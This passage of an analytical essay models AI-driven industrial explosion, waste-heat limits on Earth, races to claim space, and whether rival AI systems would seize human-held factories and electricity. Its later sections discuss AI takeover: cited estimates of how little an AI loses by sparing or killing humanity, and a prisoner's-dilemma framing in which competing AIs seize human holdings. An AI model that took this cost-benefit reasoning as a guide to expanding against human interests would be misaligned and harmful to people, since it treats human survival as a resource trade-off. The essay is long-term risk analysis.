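The table probably understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. In a separate calculation, Binder finds that an all-electric economy would double in about 17 months with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, not counting construction delays. Four hours of batteries won't last a night, so the solar figure is optimistic. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the all-electric doubling time as closer to two years than one. The headline figure of about a year therefore fits an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels.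 Oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold, but coal would last much longer, and an agent with no stake in the climate would have a reason to burn it.

### The slow first doubling

Today's economy has the wrong mix of machines for growth. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Part 2 of the series models the shift to that mix without letting people's consumption fall below its present level. Machinery and metals can double in months, but electricity takes much longer because it is already a large industry and power stations need so much equipment. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

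An agent would gain little by dismantling homes, shops and offices. Binder finds that reusing existing capital would speed up the first doubling by at most a few months, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large part of its value. Most of this capital either makes things people need or, like housing, isn't much use for building factories.

Because Binder's model protects human consumption, it leaves out what an agent could gain by cutting off people's electricity. If the agent took as much electricity from homes and offices as its industry already used, it would double its supply of the input that takes longest to expand. Building that much new supply would take roughly four years.

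Part 2 also includes a simpler model in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated economy. If they invest 13% of output, the automated economy matches the existing one in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less therefore delays this point by only about seven years, but in a race where industry doubles every year, that is enough time for about seven doublings.

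Growth could eventually be faster than in parts 1 and 2, even with existing methods. Part 3 leaves out the offices and services that only human workers need, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which would make it the better choice once robots made labour cheap. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

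Past that point, more productive machines help less and less, because each new plant still takes time to build. If capital could produce its own value r times a year, but new capital came into use only after a delay L, the actual growth rate g would satisfy:

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.7, a six-month delay lengthens industry's doubling time from 12 months to about 15. If machines became ten times as productive, industry would double in under four months with the delay and in a little over one month without it.

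### Chips, minerals and politics

Binder, commenting as djbinder, responds to the worry about chip production by arguing that chip plants would be a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy, which could start building more of them early to allow for long construction times. He admits he hasn't studied the question in detail and that one of his larger sectors could hide a chip bottleneck. He also grants that growth could slow a lot if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, though he doesn't expect that to last. His reply works better for an economy already built for growth than for the first few years. An agent starting from today's industry would have to use existing chip plants, which probably makes them some of the most valuable things humans hold.

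Some present shortages come from low investment and would ease if buyers paid more. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives the example of gas turbine makers, which together invest about $5 billion a year. If AI companies paid $200 billion rather than $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, the extra money would equal 20 years of that investment. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so they might well pay the extra. Robots don't look like a lasting obstacle either. Part 2 cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The child-sized Unitree G1 costs about $13,500, according to Binder's August 2026 essay.

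Politics limits the supply of minerals more than geology does. Binder calculates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. But FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) lists gallium, germanium and rare earths among the materials behind recent advances in AI. Latitude Media's *The AI race is really an electro industrial race led by China* describes how China began to require government approval for trade in such materials. The United States imports only hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them, but factories making motors, power electronics and chips depend on them, so a government can slow a much larger industry by withholding a small part of its inputs.

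Regulation could also slow construction. Part 3 assumes that AI removes all the time now spent on permits, which is a strong assumption while governments still control land. But in part 1, the doubling time is about 17 months even when buildings take an average of two years to come into use, so rules that slowed construction would limit growth much less than rules that stopped it. Some tasks might also remain impossible to automate. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could support an economy 20 times larger. That is a little over four doublings, or about half of what Earth's land allows, and it assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task.

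Economists often expect much less growth. Binder cites Acemoglu (2024), who predicts that AI will add a few percentage points at best. Binder replies that such forecasts depend on the implicit assumption that machines won't replace all human labour, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, objects that Binder shows very fast growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The sceptics have some historical support. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Matt Clancy argues that the world has had transformative technologies before without explosive growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* adds that labour's share of income has fallen little in the 2020s so far, so machines are not yet replacing labour as steam once replaced land.

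These objections mainly concern whether a race of this kind would begin, because an expansion race between AI systems requires industry that can run without people.

### How fast physics allows

Energy sets a firmer limit. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it, and so enough to build another. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts this at about 1.6 years for present solar power, including the whole supply chain. A power supply made of such panels can't double in less than about 13 months, however cheap everything else becomes.

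Better chemistry could cut the energy used by the best iron and aluminium plants by at most about half, because they already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum for turning ore into metal. Binder gets most of the improvement by using less material. His design is a thin plastic film, unrolled on the ground, that lasts one year instead of 25. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system generates as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. After adding the factories and the time needed to build them, he estimates that the power supply could double in about 16 days. With longer transport delays and different designs, the estimate ranges from roughly ten days to a month.

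This agrees quite well with the days or weeks that Davidson and Hadshar infer from animals, and it rests on much more detailed engineering. But the film needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and the calculation covers only energy. Binder thinks robots and chips could take longer to multiply because they need longer supply chains. A doubling time of weeks is therefore a limit on how fast the power supply could grow, not a forecast for all industry.

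### The waste-heat ceiling

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humans now release about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which has little effect on the global climate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or roughly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. The table applies the same ratio to waste heat.

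| Doublings from today | Power use (terawatts) | Heat per square metre (watts) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.03°C |
| 4 | 320 | 0.6 | 0.5°C |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 1°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 2°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 8°C |

This warming would be in addition to any from greenhouse gases. The last two rows are very rough because they apply the ratio to much larger changes than climate scientists normally use it for. But waste heat alone would clearly change the climate after about five doublings, and by the seventh it would cause more warming than a doubling of carbon dioxide.

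These figures apply to nuclear power, or power beamed down from space, since both add heat that Earth would not otherwise receive. Solar panels use sunlight that was arriving anyway, but they can still warm the planet if they are darker than the ground they cover. Bright desert sand reflects perhaps 35% of sunlight and a panel about 10%. In average sunshine of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs about 50 watts more than the sand, while supplying about 40 watts of electricity. Panels over dark forest or open sea would add much less heat, but they would shade whatever lives underneath.

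Machines can tolerate more warming than people, but they would reach a limit too. By standard estimates, a planet with oceans can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre before water vapour traps heat faster than it can escape. Earth now radiates about 240. Adding another 40 to 60 watts per square metre would take 20,000 to 30,000 terawatts of heat, which is a little over ten doublings of today's energy use. The oceans would then begin to evaporate completely.

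Agents could raise the limit that waste heat sets on power use by reflecting sunlight away. Reflecting an extra 1% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs would offset about 1,200 terawatts of waste heat. But the shade needed would double each time power use doubled. By the tenth doubling, agents would have to reflect about 17% of that sunlight, which would be bad for crops.

Agents that wanted to keep growing would therefore have to leave Earth, and soon if doublings were fast. If the first two doublings of the power supply took 6.6 years, as in Binder's transition model, and later ones took 1.2 years each, the fifth would come about ten years after full automation and the eighth less than four years later. More efficient machines could make room for only about one more doubling, because the best metal plants are already close to the thermodynamic minimum for energy use.

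Growth below the ceiling could still ruin much of the human habitat. Supplying the 2,560 terawatts of the seventh doubling from solar power on land would cover about 43% of the land, and warming would be around 4°C, based on the table, if the heat matched the power used. An agent could cause that warming without seizing any farms or power stations. If industry doubled every month, people would also get little warning from rising temperatures, because power use would go from the fifth doubling to the eighth in three months, while the surface of the ocean takes years to warm.

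Competition makes this heating harder to avoid. Suppose five equal agents share the planet and all would prefer it cooler. An agent that stops growing falls behind in the race but prevents only a fifth of the heat that the next doubling would add.

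## When does an early lead become a permanent share of space?

Waste heat would push fast-growing agents off Earth, perhaps within 15 years of full automation, and most of what they could then claim belongs to nobody. The value of a small lead on Earth depends on how they divide it. Under proportional division, each agent's share of space matches its share of industry when claiming begins. Under winner-takes-all, a small lead secures all or nearly all of space. If one of two agents has 1% more industry than the other, it gets 50.2% of space under proportional division and almost all of it under winner-takes-all. That extra 1% would therefore be worth almost any conflict under winner-takes-all, but hardly worth one under proportional division.

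### A temporary lead made permanent

In Forethought's Grabbing New Resources Argument, a country with a temporary lead in technology, output or military strength could use it to take control of things nobody yet owns, such as the high seas, patents and above all the sunlight that misses Earth. But if the United States had 60% of world output, one might expect it to get 60% of the new resources, and claiming space would then leave each country's share unchanged. Other countries would have good reason to stop it from taking more, since a country that held most of the solar system could dominate them.

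Even so, claiming would fix those shares permanently. In Forethought's example, a country with 90% of world output claims 90% of the solar system before the others catch up with its technology. Once they catch up, they still have only a tenth of the sunlight. Proportional division therefore depends on each agent's share when claiming begins. An agent that seized factories early but lost its lead by then would get nothing extra for them.

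Winner-takes-all claiming would also enlarge the lead. Forethought doesn't try to settle whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system, but gives two reasons why it might. Moving first may bring lasting advantages, and rivals might resist less if the leader could convincingly promise to respect their sovereignty.

Many outcomes lie between the two extremes. Economists often describe contests with a formula in which x is how many times larger the leader is than its rival, and k is how strongly the contest rewards size:

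leader's share = xᵏ ÷ (xᵏ + 1)

When k is 1, each side's share of space matches its share of industry. As k rises, the result gets closer to winner-takes-all. A leader with 60% of industry would need a k of about 5.4 to take 90% of space.

| Leader's share of industry | Share of space, k = 1 | k = 5.4 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2% (1% larger than its rival) | 50.2% | 51.3% | 73% |
| 55% | 55% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
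| 60% | 60% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Most people would call a contest winner-takes-all if an agent with 60% of industry secured 90% of space, but in that same contest an agent with 1% more industry than its rival would secure only 51.3%. Small leads would have to matter far more than that for a large agent to find a small stock of human-held machinery worth fighting for. That would most obviously happen in a race where whoever arrives first keeps everything.

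### Racing to the stars

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) analyses a race between two groups from the same species that start at the same place and time. Each tries to claim as much of the universe as possible with probes that copy themselves from local material when they arrive. Both groups have reached the limits of technology and can turn matter entirely into energy.

Sandberg defends the assumption that whoever claims a place keeps it for good. He argues that owners with the technology to settle space could waste their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would have used up its own for nothing. He acknowledges that this would not deter an invader with other goals. The argument is stronger between stars, where an invasion takes enormous resources, than inside the solar system, where rivals are close together.

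Secure claims protect small holdings as well as large ones. A group that claimed 10% of the nearby stars could keep them even if another group held the other 90%. The assumption that claims are secure therefore makes shares permanent, but any inequality between them has to come from the race itself.

In the race, a group's speed depends on how it divides its resources. Suppose it has matter with a total mass of R, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and turns the rest into energy to launch them. Launching a mass M takes (γ − 1)Mc² of energy, where c is the speed of light and γ is a number that equals 1 for an object at rest and rises without limit as its speed approaches c. The probes have a mass of fR, and the group has (1 − f)Rc² of energy for them. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives:

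(γ − 1) × f = 1 − f, so γ = 1/f

Relativity also says that v = c√(1 − 1/γ²), so the probes travel at:

v = c√(1 − f²)

Probes reach 87% of light speed if a group makes half its matter into probes, and 99.5% if it makes a tenth of its matter into them.

If both groups send identical probes to the same stars, the richer group needs a smaller fraction of its matter for probes, so its probes go faster. Suppose the poorer group uses half its matter for probes and the richer group has 1% more matter. On a journey of 100 light years, the richer group arrives after 115.1 years and the poorer group about four and a half months later. The richer group takes that star, and every other star in the same way, with only a 1% advantage in resources.

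This only works if the richer group can see what its rival is doing. A group that sends fewer probes can send them faster, because each gets more energy. Suppose the groups have 101 and 100 units of matter, and there are 100 stars to claim. If the richer group spreads its matter evenly, it has 1.01 units for each star. The poorer group can give up one star and spend 1.0101 units on each of the others, which gets it to 99 stars first and leaves the richer group with one. Sandberg points out that the richer group could match this strategy if it knew about it, though it might miss some of its intended targets at first.

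The richer group's advantage also disappears if both groups can reach the highest safe speed. A grain of dust explodes when a fast probe hits it, and even thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg finds that radiation damage and heating become a problem for probes made of ordinary matter once γ reaches a few, at about 95% of light speed. Heavier shielding helps, but other problems eventually set a limit. A group also needs few resources to reach such speeds. By his figures, the matter in one solar system could send 54 billion billion kilograms of probes to each of ten billion stars at 96% of light speed. A group with a thousandth of that matter could send each star far more probes than necessary, at the same speed as a richer rival.

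Sandberg compares probes travelling at the speed limit to lottery tickets, because either side's might fail on the way, and the odds of winning a star follow the ratio of the two groups' resources. A group with 60% of the resources can launch 60% of the probes, so it should win about 60% of the stars. The first group to reach a star still takes all of it, but across many stars each group's share is proportional to its resources.

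### When leaving first helps

An early start is useful only if nobody faster follows. On a journey of length L, a group that waits for a time d and then travels at speed v₂ will overtake one that left immediately at speed v₁ if:

d < L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

On a trip of a billion light years at close to light speed, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. On a trip of 100 light years, the gain has to be about 1%. Sandberg infers that rivals might wait to leave until their technology stops improving. The richer group would then win if it could see its rival's plans, so the poorer group has a reason to leave early.

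A few days' lead in building factories on Earth would therefore matter much less for reaching distant galaxies than a tiny improvement in engineering. But once everyone can travel at the same top speed, nobody can overtake, and a probe that leaves a day earlier arrives a day earlier everywhere. The expansion of the universe can make such a lead permanent, because distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. If a group settles beyond its rival's horizon, the rival can never reach it there.

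### How a poorer group can win

Sandberg also gives an example in which the group with far fewer resources arrives first. One group has 80% of a solar system's resources and the other has 20%, and both want to reach a destination 200 light years away. The richer group leaves at once at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. If the poorer group did the same, it would reach only 55% of light speed and take 361 years. Instead it spreads to nearby stars, gathers their resources, and then uses everything it has for one fast trip to the destination. It arrives after 214 years.

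The poorer group wins because the volume it controls grows with the cube of how long it expands. At 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year, after about seven years it has more than the richer group started with, and after 12 it has almost five solar systems' worth. It needs to gather resources for at least seven years to win, but gathering for more than 40 gives the richer group too long a head start.

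This is a problem for the idea that the starting stock decides who gets space. The outcome depended on how much each group had when it made its main claim, and good strategy made up for a fourfold disadvantage at the start. By the same logic, an agent with few factories on Earth might overtake one with many if it built industry sooner somewhere with more room.

But Sandberg says this example depends on a major strategic mistake by the richer group. It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and launched from there. If both groups play well, the richer one wins. The example also leaves out the time needed to turn newly reached stars into launch energy, which Sandberg elsewhere estimates at about 40 years. Adding that time would bring the poorer group's total to about 255 years, and it would lose by 15 years.

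The speeds in the example are also too low, because they imply that each group's fleet weighs as much as the whole solar system, which is more matter than either group has. If the fleets weighed a hundredth as much, both groups would travel at over 99.8% of light speed and arrive within three months of each other. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a detour to gather resources there would take far too long. Gathering first works better over much longer distances, where a faster probe has time to make up the delay.

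### The race for the Sun

Agents could compete for the Sun's energy, a large prize much closer to Earth. They could collect it with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect 380 billion terawatts, about 19 billion times the power humans use and two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

In one informal model of this race, by a writer on space governance, collectors power the mining of asteroids for material to make more collectors. Some of its growth figures come from a published plan for taking apart Mercury. The first mover has 80 times its original collecting area after four years and 150 times after five. If it began with $500 million, a rival that reacted four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. Near the end of construction, after about 36 years, the first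 mover has roughly five times as much energy as its rival. The writer thinks it could use that energy to eliminate the rival.

These figures fit together only loosely. Growing 80-fold in four years takes 6.3 doublings, or one about every seven and a half months, but growing from 80-fold to 150-fold in the fifth year takes less than one doubling. A fivefold lead is 2.3 doublings, which at the faster rate puts the rival about a year and a half behind, rather than four years. In the model, a thousandth of a full swarm also has 700 million times as much energy as Earth, which is wrong whether "Earth" means human power use or incoming sunlight.

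Growth on Earth would make the $40 billion easier for a rival to afford. If industry there doubles every year, a rival that started level with the first mover would have 16 times as much to spend after four years. Catching up would then take five times the share of output that the first mover gave up, which is a heavy burden but possibly a bearable one. If waste heat had already stopped growth on Earth, the rival would need the full 80 times that share. It might also lack the rockets to launch so much equipment at once.

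If both swarms keep growing at the same rate until they have claimed all the sunlight, a first mover with a fivefold lead in energy ends up with 83% of it and its rival with 17%. To get the rest, the first mover would have to use its extra energy to shut the rival out.

The value of a head start depends on the doubling time. The table shows the first mover's final share if two otherwise equal agents grow at the same rate until they have claimed everything.

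| Doubling time | Starts a week earlier | Starts a month earlier | Starts a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50.3% | 51.4% | 67% |
| One month | 54% | 67% | 99.98% |
| One week | 67% | 95% | Over 99.99% |

A critic of the model replied that rivals with the same technology would not wait a year to start. Anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could build it on Earth too, and would know that waiting meant falling far behind. If industry doubled every month, a year's delay would mean missing as much growth as 360 years would bring at the historical pace. Rivals would therefore start close together, and their shares would stay close.

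This is a good reply for agents that can start, but some might start late because they have no rockets or haven't yet developed the machines. The model's author also replied that a country trailing on Earth could put far more of its output into space than its rivals were willing to, and overtake them there. If that is right, controlling most of Earth's industry would not guarantee a large share of the Sun.

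Sunlight is also harder to claim permanently than a star system. Collectors closer to the Sun block light from those farther out, so a latecomer whose collectors could survive more heat might take sunlight from the first mover. Unless agents agreed on who could use which orbits, the best engineers might end up with more sunlight than the earliest arrivals.

The same writer guesses that competition on Earth will settle about 70% of who controls the long-term future, that competition for the Sun will settle about 30%, and that the race to other stars will settle almost nothing. These hunches suggest that the early period matters most, but they give little support to the argument about human-held resources, because much of the 70% reflects the possibility that somebody wins outright by controlling the most powerful AI.

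### Could a leader keep others out?

A leader that could stop everyone else from leaving Earth would not need a large lead. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* considers one way this might happen. Nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects orbit Earth, and when two collide, the fragments can cause further collisions. If these collisions multiplied out of control (Kessler syndrome) and made launches impossible, anyone who had already left might have space to themselves for years.

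Forethought's research note *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) says that if operators keep breaking the rules and the technology for avoiding and removing debris doesn't improve much, Kessler syndrome is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion. Kessler syndrome would make satellites far more expensive to operate but add very little to the cost of leaving Earth, because a rocket passes through the crowded orbits in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years.

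Deliberate pollution of Earth's orbits could be worse, but Forethought doubts that it would make launches impractical except under worst-case assumptions, because builders could add shielding and other countries might well stop the attempt. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, the author says the idea once looked potentially very important for long-term strategy but now seems "much less of a big deal". The author calls the research note rough, and Forethought doesn't rule out that someone could find a better way to deny others access.

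A country might also get most of space by owning most of the rockets. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States would get about a quarter of space if claims were based on economic output, but nearly all of it if they were based on launch capacity. Either result could count as proportional division, depending on which kind of industry people measure.

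Launch sites and rocket factories could therefore be worth far more to an agent that wants to reach space early than their small share of the world's capital suggests. This advantage might not last, since rivals can build rockets too, but the podcast lists several other first-mover advantages that could last longer: scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs by trial and error, better space robots, and material already in space that doesn't need to be launched from Earth. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to become able to dominate space but to refrain from doing so.

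### What the law says, and what rivals might agree

The main law on claims in space is the Outer Space Treaty, which has been in force since October 1967, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). Article II, in UNOOSA's published text, forbids any country to take any part of space as its own, whether by declaring sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I guarantees all states the freedom to explore and use space, and free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

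On a plain reading of the Outer Space Treaty, no country could legally own a share of space, however it acquired that share. But the treaty allows countries to use space, which could have much the same result as ownership. A country whose collectors caught nearly all the sunlight would leave little for anyone else, even if it never claimed the Sun. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view of companies extracting them. AI systems pursuing their own goals are not parties to the treaty, and might respect it only if somebody could enforce it or if they expected their rivals to respect it too.

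Forethought suggests that governments could delay large claims by requiring international approval before anyone uses certain resources, or by adopting rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They could also make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Sandberg gives a reason to settle such rules early. Groups separated by very large distances can't enforce agreements with one another, so if they leave without good rules, they may waste enormous amounts of resources.

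Rivals might also agree to share space because racing for it is risky. Forethought, writing about the benefits of superintelligence, argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. An agent that valued every extra star equally would value the two options equally, but it would still prefer the agreement if racing used up part of the pie. If racing used up a tenth, for example, an 80% chance of winning would be worth only 72% of the original pie.

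Agents that expect a winner-takes-all race might therefore agree on shares that reflect each one's chance of winning. If 1% more industry made victory certain, the stronger agent would have little reason to offer its rival anything, and both would fight hard for that 1% before they negotiated. If the chance of winning were instead roughly proportional to industry, 1% more industry would secure only about 1% more space than the rival got. The agreement would also have to hold after one side had pulled far enough ahead to take everything. Rivals that foresaw this would want to divide space while each could still defend its share.

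## What would an agent lose by leaving human holdings alone?

Rivals that could agree on shares of space could also agree to leave people's factories and power stations alone. Whether they would depends on how much they would lose by doing so. Having rivals changes that loss so much that it is easiest to start with an agent that has none.

### One agent with nobody to race

Suppose a single AI system controls the world and wants as much of the universe as it can get. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain it between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources. Nearly all of that gain would come from saving time. Growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Burning the world's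 plants and animals for fuel would also speed it up slightly, but Christiano treats that effect as negligible.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If it kept people only as computer copies of their brains, the loss might be closer to a trillionth.

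These estimates are for keeping people alive, which can require an AI to give up much less than leaving their property alone would. An AI could move everyone into shelters, take their land and factories, and let the oceans boil. Sparing Earth would delay its expansion more. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one reply puts that delay at under three years, and probably under one, if the AI did more of its growing in space.

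Leaving people their electricity could delay an agent by about four years, the time it takes to build the same amount of new supply in Binder's model. A newcomer would lose the most. The company in Forethought's example, which has $1 trillion of capital, would need almost nine years to build as much as it could seize, even if its capital doubled every year.

### What a delay costs in galaxies

An agent loses resources by delaying because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Some galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach if it leaves next year. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, which shrinks by about one light year every year when measured on a grid that stretches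 with space.

The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small percentage fall in the radius causes a fall three times as large in the volume:

share lost per year = 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year. Slower spacecraft can reach fewer galaxies, but they lose nearly the same proportion each year at any speed of at least 2% of light speed. Unused starlight adds a loss of similar size. The Sun has about 5 billion years of fuel left, so each year it radiates away about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light.

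The table uses Ord's rounded figure to convert delays into lost galaxies. It assumes that a delay on Earth delays the agent's departure for other galaxies by the same amount.

| What the agent refrains from | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Letting people die as it expands (Greenblatt's "probably") | Under a month | Under 1 in 60 billion |
| The same (Greenblatt's "very likely") | Under a year | Under 1 in 5 billion |
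| Wrecking Earth | Under three years | Under 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Taking people's electricity | About four years | About 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Taking all other capital, as a newcomer with $1 trillion | Almost nine years | About 1 in 600 million |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of about two days to five years, which covers everything in the table except the newcomer's case. Even a newcomer would lose only a very small fraction of what it could eventually have.

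The loss is still enormous in absolute terms. A month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, or billions of stars. Bostrom (2003), in *Utilitas*, cites an estimate that each century of delay forfeits at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives in our supercluster of galaxies alone, although he objects to one of the estimate's assumptions. Ord (2020) responds to this reasoning in *The precipice* by arguing that the relative loss is what matters.

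An AI might not agree with Ord. If it were willing to use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, it would spare them. But if it valued every star equally and Earth as much as one star, it would not give up billions of stars for Earth, however small a fraction of the total they were. So the smallness of the fraction protects people only if the AI's concern for them grows with its wealth. Christiano thinks this kind of concern is common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

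### An AI that doesn't care at all

Soares argues in his post that complete indifference to people is enough for an AI to kill everyone. Such an AI could take both the energy in living things and the much greater energy in the Sun. It would leave the biosphere alone only if harvesting it took more energy than it supplied. Even then, Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light, because the AI would have no reason to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, as Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

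Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. All the living matter on Earth holds enough energy to supply present human power use for about 30 years, which could be useful to an agent that was just starting out. But coal reserves hold about as much, and machines to dig and burn coal already exist. Solar panels covering all of Earth's land would collect that much energy in about five weeks. The fuel in forests is therefore a weak reason to destroy them, but it would be enough for an agent that saw no value in them.

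His other argument is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them all forever. If leaving them free added more than one in 5 billion to the AI's chance of defeat, that risk would be worse for it than a year's delay. But Christiano thinks an advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from humans to much less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would not take much more in resources than feeding the humans.

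If policing takes so few resources, then even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh everything else a lone AI stood to gain or lose. Soares doubts it would have a preference in our favour. He writes that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human values in full. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that an AI that doesn't care about people would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends. The page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* in the online supplement to his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

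Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them slightly, or somebody else, such as aliens it met later, might offer it something in return for sparing them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and works. It could fail because the AI never gets round to acting on it, since human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. A reader who commented on the notes accepted much of the reasoning but put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%. Both estimates are guesses, since nobody has built such an AI.

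### Two rivals and what humans hold

Greenblatt also says that slight concern for people may not be enough if several AI systems are in a massive industrial race and can't coordinate, because any system that tried to keep people alive might lose a substantial fraction of its resources. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An agent that gets a couple of days ahead of the others can end up with a much larger share, even though society as a whole would gain almost nothing in the long run if everyone sped up by the same amount.

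Suppose an agent falls a month behind an equal rival and industry doubles once a year. Under proportional division, it gets 48.6% of space rather than 50%. That loss of 1.4 percentage points is nearly a billion times as large as the one part in 60 billion that a lone agent loses from the same delay. A two-day delay would reduce its share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Christiano's couple of days would matter much only if industry doubled within weeks or the contest were close to winner-takes-all, as a war might be.

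Suppose two AI systems each hold 45% of the world's industry and humans hold the other 10%. If one system takes everything humans have, it holds 55% to its rival's 45%. By the time-lead formula, that is a lead of 0.29 doublings, or about 106 days if industry doubles once a year. If each system instead started with 5% and humans had 90%, taking everything would give one system 95% to its rival's 5%, a lead of 4.2 doublings, or more than four years. But if each system takes half of what humans have, both end up with 50% in either example, so neither gains a lead.

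To see what each system would choose, assume for now that humans stay out of space and the two systems divide all of it. Let c be everything an agent loses by fighting for human holdings and getting them to work, measured in percentage points of space. Each agent that takes any of the holdings loses the full c.

| What happens | Proportional division, humans hold 10% | Proportional division, humans hold 90% | Winner-takes-all |
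|---|---|---|---|
| Neither takes anything | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each on average |
| One takes everything | 55 − c for the taker, 45 for its rival | 95 − c for the taker, 5 for its rival | 100 − c for the taker, 0 for its rival |
| Both take half | 50 − c each | 50 − c each | 50 − c each on average |

Under proportional division with humans holding 10%, an agent whose rival leaves the human holdings alone can go from 50 points to 55 − c by taking them, where c is the number of points it gives up to do so. If the rival takes them, the agent can go from 45 to 50 − c by taking half. It gains 5 − c either way, so if c is below 5, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which both take the holdings and each finishes with less than the 50 points it would have had if neither did.

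If humans hold 90% of resources, the dilemma exists even when taking them means giving up as much as 45 percentage points of space. Under winner-takes-all, that limit rises to 50 points, even if humans hold very little, because a lead of any size wins everything. An agent might then give up nearly half of space, almost everything it could expect to get if both sides held back, to take a few factories.

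The dilemma can disappear if humans would have claimed space too. Suppose they would have got 10% of it under proportional division, leaving 45% for each AI system. If each system takes half of the human holdings and loses c percentage points by doing so, it ends up with 50 − c. When c is below 5, both systems do better than they would by holding back, so they share an interest in taking what humans have, and better cooperation between them would only make that easier. When c is between 5 and 10, each would want to take the holdings only if its rival didn't.

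With more rivals, an agent has more reason to seize human holdings first. Suppose ten AI systems hold 9% of Earth's resources each, humans hold 10%, and humans again stay out of space. A system that took all the human holdings would raise its share of space from 10% to 19%, before subtracting any losses from the seizure, and would have more than twice as much as any rival. If the other nine had already started dividing the human holdings, the last to join would gain only one percentage point. An agent that expected others to seize them might therefore hurry, even if it would have been content for everyone to wait.

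### Impatient agents

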